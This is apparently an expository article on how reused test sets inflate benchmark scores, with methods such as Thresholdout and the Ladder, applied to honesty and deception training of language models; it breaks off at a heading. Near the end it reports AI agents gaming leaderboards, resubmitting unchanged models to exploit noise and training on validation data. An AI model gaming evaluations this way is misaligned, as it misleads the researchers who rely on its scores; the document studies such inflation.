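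Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the model doesn't depend on the test questions. A recipe designed in response to earlier scores depends partly on which questions are on the test, so the worst error across $k$ models scored on $n$ questions can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) explain in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. To keep the worst error constant, a team then needs a number of questions proportional to $k$, rather than to $\log k$ as with fixed models.

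### How a vote among random guesses gets a high score

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the faster growth with an analyst who knows nothing about the subject. The test has yes-or-no questions with a hidden answer key. The analyst can submit complete answer sheets and see their scores, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill in $k$ answer sheets by flipping coins.
2. Submit them all and read the scores.
3. Throw away every sheet that scored below half.
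4. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

Here is an invented example with nine questions and five sheets:

| Sheet | Answers to questions 1 to 9 | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden key | Y N N Y Y N Y N Y | | |
| 1 | Y N N N Y Y Y Y Y | 6 | yes |
| 2 | Y Y Y N Y N N N N | 4 | no |
| 3 | Y N N Y N Y Y Y N | 5 | yes |
| 4 | N Y Y Y N N Y Y N | 3 | no |
| 5 | N N N Y Y Y N N Y | 6 | yes |
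| Majority of 1, 3 and 5 | Y N N Y Y Y Y Y Y | 7 | |

The vote gets seven answers right, although no single sheet gets more than six. On nine new questions it would average 4.5 correct answers, like any other set of coin flips.

With 400 questions, the score of a coin-flip sheet has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the sheets that survive step 3 average about 52%. Each survivor therefore has about a 52% chance of being right on any given question. The sheets' mistakes are unrelated, so voting cancels most of them out, while the slight lean towards the key adds up. The normal approximation gives these gains over 50%, all of them false:

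| Sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 150 | 7 points | 13 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 21 points |

With ten sheets, voting does no better than picking the highest-scoring one. The difference becomes serious only at a hundred or more scores, which is a lot for a human team but about what Chen and colleagues' five agents produced in two days.

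Only the final sheet depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough. Rounding the scores also helps little, because Blum and Hardt's theorem still holds if every released score is off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 points here.

An honesty project differs from this example in three ways. The analyst chooses each answer separately and at random, whereas a new recipe changes the answers to many related questions together. The mistakes on the random sheets are also unrelated, while successive versions of one model tend to lie on the same questions. Finally, the analyst can combine sheets question by question without producing a model that behaves that way. The closest equivalent in training is probably to average the weights of all the checkpoints that scored well. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ bound is therefore a worst case, and studies of ordinary practice have usually found much less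 overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), for example, cites evidence that lower accuracy on rebuilt image benchmarks came mostly from differences between the old and new images.

### Why two possible answers give the least protection

Feldman and colleagues asked what happens when each question has $m$ possible answers instead of two. They proved that, for moderate $k$ and ignoring logarithmic factors, nobody starting without knowledge of the answers can gain more than about

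$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{nm}}$$

over random guessing. The same false gain therefore takes at least about $m$ times as many scores. Their own practical method, a weighted vote, gained only about $\sqrt{k/(nm^2)}$. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible.

Giving each question more possible answers helps because scores from guessing then vary less by chance, so selecting the highest score rewards luck less. A random guess among $m$ answers is right with probability $1/m$, so for large $m$ the standard error of the score on $n$ questions is about $\sqrt{1/(nm)}$. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for two possible answers and 0.16 for 1,000.

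Here $m$ counts possible answers, not grades. An image classifier with 1,000 labels is also graded only right or wrong, but changing a wrong label usually produces another wrong label. On a typical honesty question, the model tells either the truth or the tempting falsehood, so changing the answer also changes the grade, and $m$ is 2, its smallest possible value. The two-answer version of TruthfulQA fits this description exactly. On MASK, the model can also lower its lie rate by evading the question.

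Feldman and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 labels, support this. Their most effective method chose only between the two labels that an existing model rated most likely for each image. Even with this simplification, using 5,000 test-set scores raised measured accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

They also suggest reading $n$ as the number of hard questions, since the easy ones can be answered without the scores. Suppose training could plausibly change whether the model gets a question right on only 100 of the 400 questions. The majority vote with 150 sheets would then gain about 25 percentage points on those 100 questions, but 6 points overall instead of 13. A team that focuses on its results in the hard category is therefore looking at the score that is easiest to inflate.

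### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that makes a test set reusable by revealing very little about it. In an honesty project it would need two sets of questions: an open set that the team can study freely, and a guarded set that only the program sees. In the original version, the training data serve as the open set. The other inputs are a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. For each new model, the program does the following:

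1. It measures the lie rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than $T$ plus some random noise, it returns the open set's rate. The team learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, it returns the guarded set's rate with noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person's record. Here each test question takes the place of a person's record. If no single question noticeably affects what the team learns, the team can't fit its recipes to those particular questions.

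The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer about $m$ models is within $\tau$ of the true rate. It lasts until the open set has been seriously misleading $B$ times. For small budgets, the number of guarded questions in Dwork and colleagues' theorem works out at

$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

For ten models, a budget of one, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 10 points, that is about a million questions.

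Dwork and colleagues write that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for a simulation. It had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables. The variables had no relation to the yes-or-no labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst checked each variable against the holdout set, then combined the 500 that looked most predictive in the training data into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout set was over 63%. With a threshold of 4 percentage points, Thresholdout's estimate stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

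Even the looser settings fail with a few hundred questions. If a team splits 400 questions into 200 open and 200 guarded, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 4.6 points in the running example. A model with no overfitting would cross a 4-point threshold about 38% of the time and use up the budget. A threshold wide enough to prevent this would allow inflation as large as the improvements the team hopes to find.

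### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder gives up on scoring every model and keeps track only of the best one so far. It was designed for machine-learning competitions, where entrants can submit again and again. Its inputs are the test questions and a step size $\eta$. For each new model:

1. The program measures the lie rate but doesn't show it.
2. If the rate is more than $\eta$ below the last released value, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and releases it.
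3. Otherwise, it repeats the last released value.

With a step of 5 points, measured rates of 30%, 27%, 24% and 21% would appear as 30%, 30%, 25% and 25%. The team can't respond to small changes, many of which are noise.

The proof counts the sequences of feedback a team could see. There are relatively few, because a rate between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times. This limits the number of models the team could have trained, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error for all of them at once. The resulting error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however the team uses the feedback. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of models $k$, but shrinks slowly as the number of questions $n$ increases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) likewise finds that an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ questions,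 so halving the error takes about eight times as many. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness.

Blum and Hardt's guarantee is too weak to be useful for a small test. With ten rounds and 400 questions, their formula bounds the error at about 40 percentage points, even with the best step size.

They also offer a practical version, which they describe as mainly heuristic, that needs no step size. It releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference, or about 2.1 points in the running example. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a real competition, with 3,600 test samples behind the public scores, this version produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. In an experiment with 4,000 labels, they adapted the majority vote to inflate the score as much as possible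 under this version. The final score was no further from the truth than the best of $k$ random guesses would be. This means the winner's curse remains, so a team using the Ladder still has to score its final model on new questions.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and release a single bit per model: either it beat the best so far, or it didn't. The team sets a maximum of $T$ rounds and $K$ improvements in advance. With at least 95% probability, the measured rate of the model that makes the $j$-th improvement is then within

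$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

of its true rate, for every $j$ at once. $N_j$ is the number of ways the earlier improvements could have been spread over the rounds, and the $\delta_j$ are shares of the permitted 5%. With 400 questions, ten rounds, at most three improvements and equal shares, the margins are 7.7, 9.3 and 10.2 points. Ten models fixed in advance would have a margin of 8.7 points, so adaptivity costs very little here. The margins are wide mainly because the test is small, and a fall from 30% to 24% would be lost in them. Reducing the third margin to 3 points would take about 4,650 questions.

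Hiding the scores also seems to do little harm to model quality. Bertran and colleagues had Claude-based agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks, and agents that received one bit per model did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The smallest validation sets had 5,000 examples, though. With 400 questions, the bit would often be wrong about small improvements.

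Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder can certify an honesty project's result on a few hundred questions. The practical Ladder is still worth adopting because it takes little effort and stops a team from redesigning its recipe after a 1-point change.

The Ladder's protection also depends on tracking a single number. If a team tracks lies, evasions, refusals and accuracy, a model can set a record on one measure or on some weighting of several, and each record reveals information about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that with only about $\log k$ measures, the number of test examples needed in the worst case can grow like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\log k$.

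Allouah and Duchi tested the idea on four language-model benchmarks with a more realistic version of the majority vote. Each submission was a router that sent every question to one of two models at random, and a final router combined the promising ones by voting. They allowed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, the final router falsely took first place in 49% of trials on average. The figure was 95% when the leaderboard released each router's task-by-task results unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task. On held-out questions, the final router never came first. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem, and ten rounds are far fewer than the thousands of submissions they tested.

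### Fitting questions, fitting format and contamination

A falling lie rate can also mislead for reasons unrelated to adaptive choices. The table compares three explanations for the same improvement on the original test.

| Explanation | What the team or model has picked up | Lie rate on fresh questions of the same kind | More direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the questions | Choices that happen to suit these particular questions | Goes back up | Fresh questions |
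| Fitting the format or grader | An answer style that the benchmark rewards | Stays low | Another format, another grader or hand labels |
| Contamination | The test questions themselves, through the training data | Goes back up | A search of the training data |

Keeping the test hidden prevents most contamination but, as Allouah and Duchi note, it doesn't prevent fitting to the questions.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated very small models by training them on the public test questions of HELM-Lite, a collection of ten language tasks. One model with 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, higher than every model on the leaderboard at the time, but below 3% on each of the other nine tasks. Those tasks differ in kind from MMLU, so the experiment doesn't show how the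 model would do on new MMLU questions, but it is hard to believe that a model this small had learned the material.

Fresh questions expose contamination only if they are new to the model. Questions a team collects later from the same websites may already be in the training data, so Bertran and colleagues recommend data from after the model's training cutoff. Contamination of the starting model matters less when comparing rounds, because every round inherits it. The greater danger is that a later round's training data include test questions or close paraphrases of them.

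Fitting to the format is harder to detect. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same extra training on each type of task, the gaps shrank to about half a point.

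Memorised questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage when the test compared how likely the model found each possible answer. They had a large advantage when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, in the style of MMLU. The newer models were evidently better at multiple-choice tests, so new multiple-choice questions would have shown the same lead.

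In honesty training, a model could raise its score by learning to prefer TruthfulQA answers that begin with "No", and the score would stay high on fresh questions written in the same way. The score would be correct in one sense, because the model does choose fewer false answers on questions of that kind, but it wouldn't show that the model had become more honest elsewhere. If the same grader marks the answers to the fresh questions, they also won't reveal lies that the grader misses because of the model's new style.

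Honesty projects can adapt the extra practice in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study as a control. The project team trains a copy of the starting model on the benchmark's format, using material unrelated to honesty, and compares this copy with the honesty-trained model. Any improvement that both models share comes from learning the format.

Retraining from a short description can help detect a model that has learned from the test data. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Many agents trained on those examples, and 38 of 102 checkpoints scored more than 10% better on the validation set than on held-out data. For each checkpoint, a new agent then got a description of the method, at most 128 tokens (word fragments) long, and retrained the model without seeing the validation examples. The retrained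 model failed to match the original's validation score for all 38 of these checkpoints, but for only 6 of the other 64. The check works because a short description can't contain the test answers. A training method that fools the grader would still pass, because it can be described in a sentence.

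## How much test reuse has inflated scores in practice

Reusing a test may inflate scores far less in ordinary projects than the worst-case bounds allow. Two studies from October 2026 measured the inflation directly and got very different results. In one, choosing models by their test scores raised those scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points on average, depending on the model and task. In the other, loops that reused 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points too high. Most older evidence supports the smaller figures.

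### New images for old benchmarks

By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. If the models had mainly adapted to those images, newer models would have little advantage on fresh ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this with a new CIFAR-10 test set in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models, but less for the newer ones.

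A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the experiment to ImageNet. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and had people label them under the original instructions. Every model scored lower than before, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The new accuracy followed the old one closely:

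$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69\times\text{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11\times\text{old} - 20.2$$

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. For example, the best CIFAR-10 model led an older standard model by 4.9 points on the old images and 10.3 on the new ones. If each generation of models had overfit more than the last, such leads would have shrunk.

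Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three new ImageNet test sets that differed in how readily human labellers had matched each image to its category. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test set for the set that best matched the old images, but 2 points higher for the set with the most recognisable images. Although all the images had correct labels, the way the researchers selected them changed accuracy by 14 points.

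This sensitivity makes a rebuilt test poor at detecting small amounts of inflation. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have raised every model's old score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. A harder test also tends to widen the gaps between models, and this could hide some extra overfitting in the newer ones.

### Competitions with a hidden test set

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part, which should therefore be equally hard. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set and can see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores stay hidden until the end. If entrants overfit the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones.

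In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, of which 34 were scored by plain accuracy. In all but five of those 34, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, and it was positive about as often as negative.

Overfitting should be worst among the leading submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% in the four largest of these competitions. The clearest sign of overfitting was a public score about 1 point too high, in a competition with 24,532 submissions and about 60,000 public questions. In a speech-recognition competition with almost as many submissions and only 3,171 public questions, the leaders scored slightly higher on the private questions than on the public ones. A more sensitive test found gaps between public and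 private scores that were larger than chance would produce in several competitions, especially among the leaders, but the gaps were small.

One of the five exceptions had a split that wasn't random. The other four had very little test data. One had 90 public questions, two had 100 and 209 private ones, and one drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as examples of overfitting, partly because such small sets give noisy scores. Their choice is reasonable, but it excludes the competitions closest in size to a small honesty benchmark. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, ten times as many as MASK has released publicly.

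### Similar models make the same mistakes

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for these mild results, which is that models tend to make similar mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes would have agreed in this way on only 62%.

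Similarity between models limits overfitting because a lucky draw of questions helps similar models about equally. By a standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models chosen in advance, all to within 1 point, with 95% probability. Accounting for the 85% agreement between models raises that number of models about fourfold.

Mania and colleagues also examined a program that searches for better model designs, using earlier results to choose what to try next. The models it found agreed on more than 97% of the CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that similarity also helps limit overfitting to a reused test set when each choice depends on previous scores.

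Similarity translates directly into the candidate-specific noise that causes the winner's curse. If any two candidates receive the same grade on a share $\eta$ of $n$ questions, and their true rates are about equal, the noise is roughly

$$\sigma_e = \sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{2n}}$$

In the running example, two scorings of an unchanged model agree on 82% of the questions, while unrelated answers would agree on 58%. The formula gives 1.5 points for 400 questions. Successive rounds of an honesty project may therefore be about as similar to one another as the ImageNet models are, but the project has far fewer questions.

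### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measured inflation without having to build a new test. The researchers used two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the much simpler MNIST-1D, and three language tasks: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For each benchmark they took eight kinds of model and repeated this procedure 30 times for each:

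1. Randomly divide the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the seed, and train a model with each.
3. Score all 30 models on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the best model on the validation set and the best on the test set, and compare their test scores.

Both picks come from the same 30 models, so only the questions used to choose them differ. Because the validation and test sets are random samples of equal size, the two picks are equally good on average. The gap between their test scores therefore measures inflation, the difference between a model's score on the questions used to choose it and its score on new questions.

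The average gap was positive for every model on every benchmark. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, with about 11,000 test images, and from 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, with about 509 test questions. There was no gap in 41% of the MNIST-1D runs and 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because the same model scored highest on both sets.

In the main comparison, which covered MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation of the scores across repeated runs in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The same was true in 15 of the 16 combinations for RTE and CoLA. If every team had tuned on the test set, the eight models would have kept the same order on three benchmarks, and two adjacent models with nearly equal scores would have swapped places on each of the other two.

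Inflation smaller than the run-to-run variation is hard to notice in a single run, but it can still do harm. Averaging several runs reduces the random variation but not the inflation, which always raises the score. The experiment also chose settings by random search, so earlier scores never influenced later choices. The researchers accept that a person or program learning from earlier scores could overfit more.

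### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

The much larger figures come from Hu and Tang, whose loop improved a model's written instructions without changing its weights. The loop started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." Each round, the model received its current instruction and four examples it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program scored them on a set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. A full run of 20 rounds scored up to 80 candidates on the same questions.

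Hu and Tang ran the loop with 16, 64 or 256 selection questions and checked the results on 600 held-out questions. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set gave more precise scores without giving the model more to learn from. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). These are the averages over eight runs per setting, in percentage points:

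| Qwen2.5 model and task | Inflation with 16, 64 and 256 questions | Real gain with 16, 64 and 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3, 8.0, 1.4 | 13.7, 18.5, 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6, 5.4, 1.3 | 14.0, 19.8, 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2, 5.3, 2.7 | −0.6, 0.0, −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6, 12.2, 4.9 | 1.5, −1.1, 3.1 |

With 16 questions, the Banking77 loops appeared to gain 12.5 points but ended slightly worse than they started. On TREC, using too few questions also led to worse instructions, because the loop often kept a worse version or rejected a better one. On GSM8K, there was little real improvement to find, and the larger question set didn't clearly help.

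Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, an established program for optimising prompts. With 16 validation questions, its validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and by 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was 1.2. With 256 questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

### A lucky incumbent

A lucky score can also make a later improvement look like a failure. Suppose the best round of an honesty project has a true lie rate of 28% but scored 24% because the test questions happened to suit it. The next recipe has a true rate of 26% and scores 26%. It is better but appears 2 points worse, so the team drops it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The current winner keeps its advantage for as long as the team compares new candidates with it on the same questions.

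Some of their results fit this idea. With 16 questions, changes that replaced a previously selected instruction looked 5.2 points better than they were, while a calculation for fresh questions predicted an overestimate of 9.7 points. This would happen if the earlier instruction had scored well partly by luck, because measuring the new instruction's gain against that inflated score makes the gain look smaller.

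It is less clear that lock-in makes a project miss real improvements. In runs with 256 selection questions, only 1.7% of candidates in the second half beat the current instruction on those questions, while 16% beat it on the held-out ones. But most of these held-out gains were within one standard error of zero, and only 2.3% of candidates gained more than 1.8 points. In one setting, Hu and Tang also drew new selection questions every round. This didn't increase the final gain, although three runs are too few to rule out a benefit.

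An honesty team could at least rescore its best model whenever it tests a new one. This would remove the luck in the model's sampled answers, but its score could still be too high because the test questions happen to suit it.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

To avoid keeping changes that scored well by luck, Hu and Tang built a rule that used an earlier pilot run to estimate how much of each measured gain was real. The rule kept a candidate only if its expected real gain was positive. In isolated decisions with 16 fresh questions, keeping every apparent improvement lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better than that.

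Over complete runs with 16 reused questions, however, the pilot-based rule left models 2.1 points less accurate than simple acceptance did (standard error 1.1). Splitting the questions and requiring a significant result also did not beat simple acceptance over complete runs.

This may be partly because stricter rules mostly accept fewer changes without increasing the share that are good. In the isolated decisions, simple acceptance kept a candidate 44% of the time, and 58% of the changes it kept were harmful. The pilot-based rule kept a candidate 8% of the time, and 59% of the changes it kept were harmful. Hu and Tang also suggest that lock-in may already make simple acceptance more cautious when the questions are reused.

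### Test size explains most of the difference

The table compares the inflation in both October studies with a rough estimate, which is the noise formula above multiplied by the winner's-curse factor for each number of candidates. The estimate assumes that all candidates are equally good and agree on 85% of questions.

| Experiment | Questions | Candidates | Measured inflation | Rough calculation |
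|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction loop | 16 | up to 80 | 13 to 20 points | 17 points |
| Instruction loop | 64 | up to 80 | 5 to 12 points | 8 points |
| Instruction loop | 256 | up to 80 | 1 to 5 points | 4 points |
| Test-set tuning, RTE | 509 | 30 | 1.3 to 2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Test-set tuning, MNIST-1D | 736 | 30 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Test-set tuning, MRPC | 750 | 30 | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
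| Test-set tuning, CoLA | 1,763 | 30 | 0.2 to 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Test-set tuning, CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 30 | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

The two studies' results are consistent once test size is taken into account. They overlap at a few hundred questions, and one simple formula roughly predicts the inflation for tests of 16 to 11,000 questions. The formula tends to overestimate inflation in the tuning experiments, probably because some settings really were better than others. On CIFAR-10, the models must also have agreed on more than 85% of the images, since nearly all the models were over 90% accurate.

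The number of candidates matters much less than the number of questions. Increasing the candidates from 30 to 80 raises the expected inflation by about a fifth, while cutting the questions from 11,040 to 16 raises it about 26-fold. The three Kaggle accuracy competitions with the most submissions each had more than 24,000 submissions and at least 3,171 questions in the public test set. Their leaders' public scores were at most about 1 point too high.

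The similarity of the candidates doesn't explain the difference either. In Hu and Tang's loops, a new instruction got the same grade as the current one on roughly 80% to 97% of questions, which is close to the agreement between ImageNet models. Comparing similar candidates reduces the noise, but 16 questions are still too few for a precise comparison.

Learning from earlier scores seems to inflate results further. GEPA builds new instructions from ones that have already done well on its validation questions. Where its gains were badly overstated, the error was 1.1 to 1.9 times what Hu and Tang's winner's-curse formula predicted. Adaptive reuse may explain the excess, though the formula's other assumptions could also be responsible. With 256 questions, both the predicted and measured errors were small.

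### Small gains and unselected baselines

The same inflation matters more when the real improvement is small. On TREC, an error of 1.4 points hardly changes a gain of 24. Some inflation would also matter little on ImageNet, where accuracy rose by 26 points between AlexNet, an influential early model, and the best model in Recht and colleagues' study. In late rounds of an honesty project, researchers are more likely to be trying to detect gains of a few points.

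Hu and Tang created a similar situation by starting the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had already improved. With 16 questions, the reported further gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0, so about a quarter of the reported gain on TREC and almost half of it on Banking77 was still false. These figures are averages over eight runs, half of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results.

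Tuning on the test set can change rankings when only one team does it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, the order stayed the same because every model had the same number of attempts and received a similar boost. But DistilBERT, the weakest model on MRPC, scored 82.7% when tuned on the test questions, which would have put it ahead of two competitors tuned on validation questions.

A multi-round honesty project compares a final model that has benefited from many rounds of selection with a starting model that usually hasn't. The inflation therefore doesn't cancel when the team subtracts one lie rate from the other.

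### A few hundred honesty questions

None of these experiments measured lying, so applying their results to honesty training is an inference. For a project with a few hundred questions and about ten rounds, inflation probably falls between the levels found in the two bodies of evidence, at about 1 to 4 points. The loops with 256 questions and the RTE models with 509 both showed inflation roughly in this range, and the running example gives 2.3 points for the best of ten equally honest models.

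If the measured lie rate falls from 30% to 24%, inflation of this size would mean the real fall was 2 to 5 points. Reuse alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it could explain more than half. Reuse could easily produce a false fall of 2 points, but not one of 20.

The estimate could be too low for a project that tries many more recipes or reads its test failures closely when designing new ones. In Hu and Tang's earlier runs, the model saw mistakes from the selection questions, and scores were inflated by 16.5 points with 16 questions and 2.5 points with 256, compared with 13.6 and 1.7 in the later runs. These differences are within the noise, and other parts of the design had changed too. An honesty team might also use failed questions more effectively than a small Qwen model does.

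The risk of inflated scores is much greater when a team chooses recipes by their results on a subset of the test, because only the questions in that subset affect the choice. For example, a team with 400 questions may choose its next recipe by looking at the 50 questions about company figures. If all ten recipes are equally honest on that subject and the answers vary as much as in the running example, the highest-scoring one will look about 6.5 points more honest than it is.

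## Repeated scoring in honesty and lie-detection experiments

Most measurements of inflation come from image recognition, general language tasks and prompt writing. Three 2026 projects on honesty or lie detection reused test scores in much the same way. None rescored its winner on fresh questions from the same test, so none measured inflation directly. But each held out some other test, which gives an idea of how far its gains carried over.

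### The best of 163 methods

In Chen and colleagues' deception experiment, agents tried 163 training methods on Gemma-2-2B. To guide their search, they used three MASK subsets, which covered factual questions, text continuation and disinformation. The winning method used pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one.

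This recipe closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Anthropic's announcement of the study also gives 85%, the average over several searches, one of which produced the 82% result. The average is less sensitive to one lucky search, but it has the same upward bias because it includes only the winning score from each search.

Chen and colleagues concede this bias but don't estimate its size. For a rough limit, suppose each subset has 200 questions, the average for the study's benchmarks, and the untrained model is honest on half of them. A method that closes 82% of the gap is then honest on 91%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. That is 4.0% of the 50-point gap, and averaging over three subsets reduces it to 2.3%. If all 163 methods were equally good, the top scorer would look better than it is by about 6% of the gap. If the untrained model were already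 honest on 80% of the questions, this would rise to 10%, because the error is divided by a smaller gap.

The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods ranged from almost no improvement to 82%. Luck can't explain most of the best method's gain, but it could easily account for the order of the top few methods.

Selection matters more in the comparison with human researchers. Anthropic's chart puts the agents' 85% next to 20% for six experienced safety researchers. The 85% averages only the best result from each long search, whereas the 20% averages all the human proposals, each of which Chen and colleagues trained with three seeds. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the top human proposal. The humans also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

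Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model, which accounted for 26 of the 39 flagged attempts at cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat of an already effective method, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner. But agents still had a reason to repeat submissions, because the leaderboard ranked each one by its score and a bad repeat wasted only computing time. If the leaderboard had averaged each method's scores, repeats would have made the ranking more accurate.

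Results also vary between whole searches. In the sycophancy project, which tried to stop a model giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' working environment to see which mattered. Removing the shared leaderboard and forum lowered the final result from 23.3% to 17.1%. They call this only suggestive, because each condition had one search and repeated searches under the same condition differed by more than gaps like this one.

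### When a held-out benchmark helps to choose

The agents never saw DeceptionBench, which Chen and colleagues first used as an ordinary held-out test of the leaderboard's top method. That method beat the untrained model, as did the top methods in the other nine projects on their own held-out benchmarks. If none of the methods had any effect, all ten would beat the untrained model only about once in 1,000 times.

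They then used DeceptionBench a second time, to decide which of the top three methods to test further, which made it a selection set. The resulting bias is small with only three candidates. If each method answered 150 scenarios once and any two methods received the same grade on 82% of them, choosing the highest-scoring of three equally good methods would inflate the chosen method's score by about 2 points. Choosing among all 163 would have inflated it by more than 6 points.

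For the final test, Chen and colleagues used Petri, whose scores had not influenced any of their earlier choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the trained model and rated the worst dishonesty in each conversation from 1 to 10. Petri shares no scenarios or format with MASK or DeceptionBench, so a model can't do well on it by fitting either benchmark. But the ratings come from a language model, and a change in the trained model's style could affect them.

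The winning recipe also improved performance on DeceptionBench when used to train Gemma-2-9B, which is about 4.5 times larger than the first model. This is useful evidence about the recipe because the larger model's improvement could not have come from a lucky set of weights in the smaller one.

An audit is no longer independent once someone optimises for it. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time using Petri scores to guide the search. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because the best attempt was selected using Petri scores, the 65% is biased upward in a way that the released model's score is not, and the true difference is probably larger than 7 percentage points.

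### Audit scores from bottom to top

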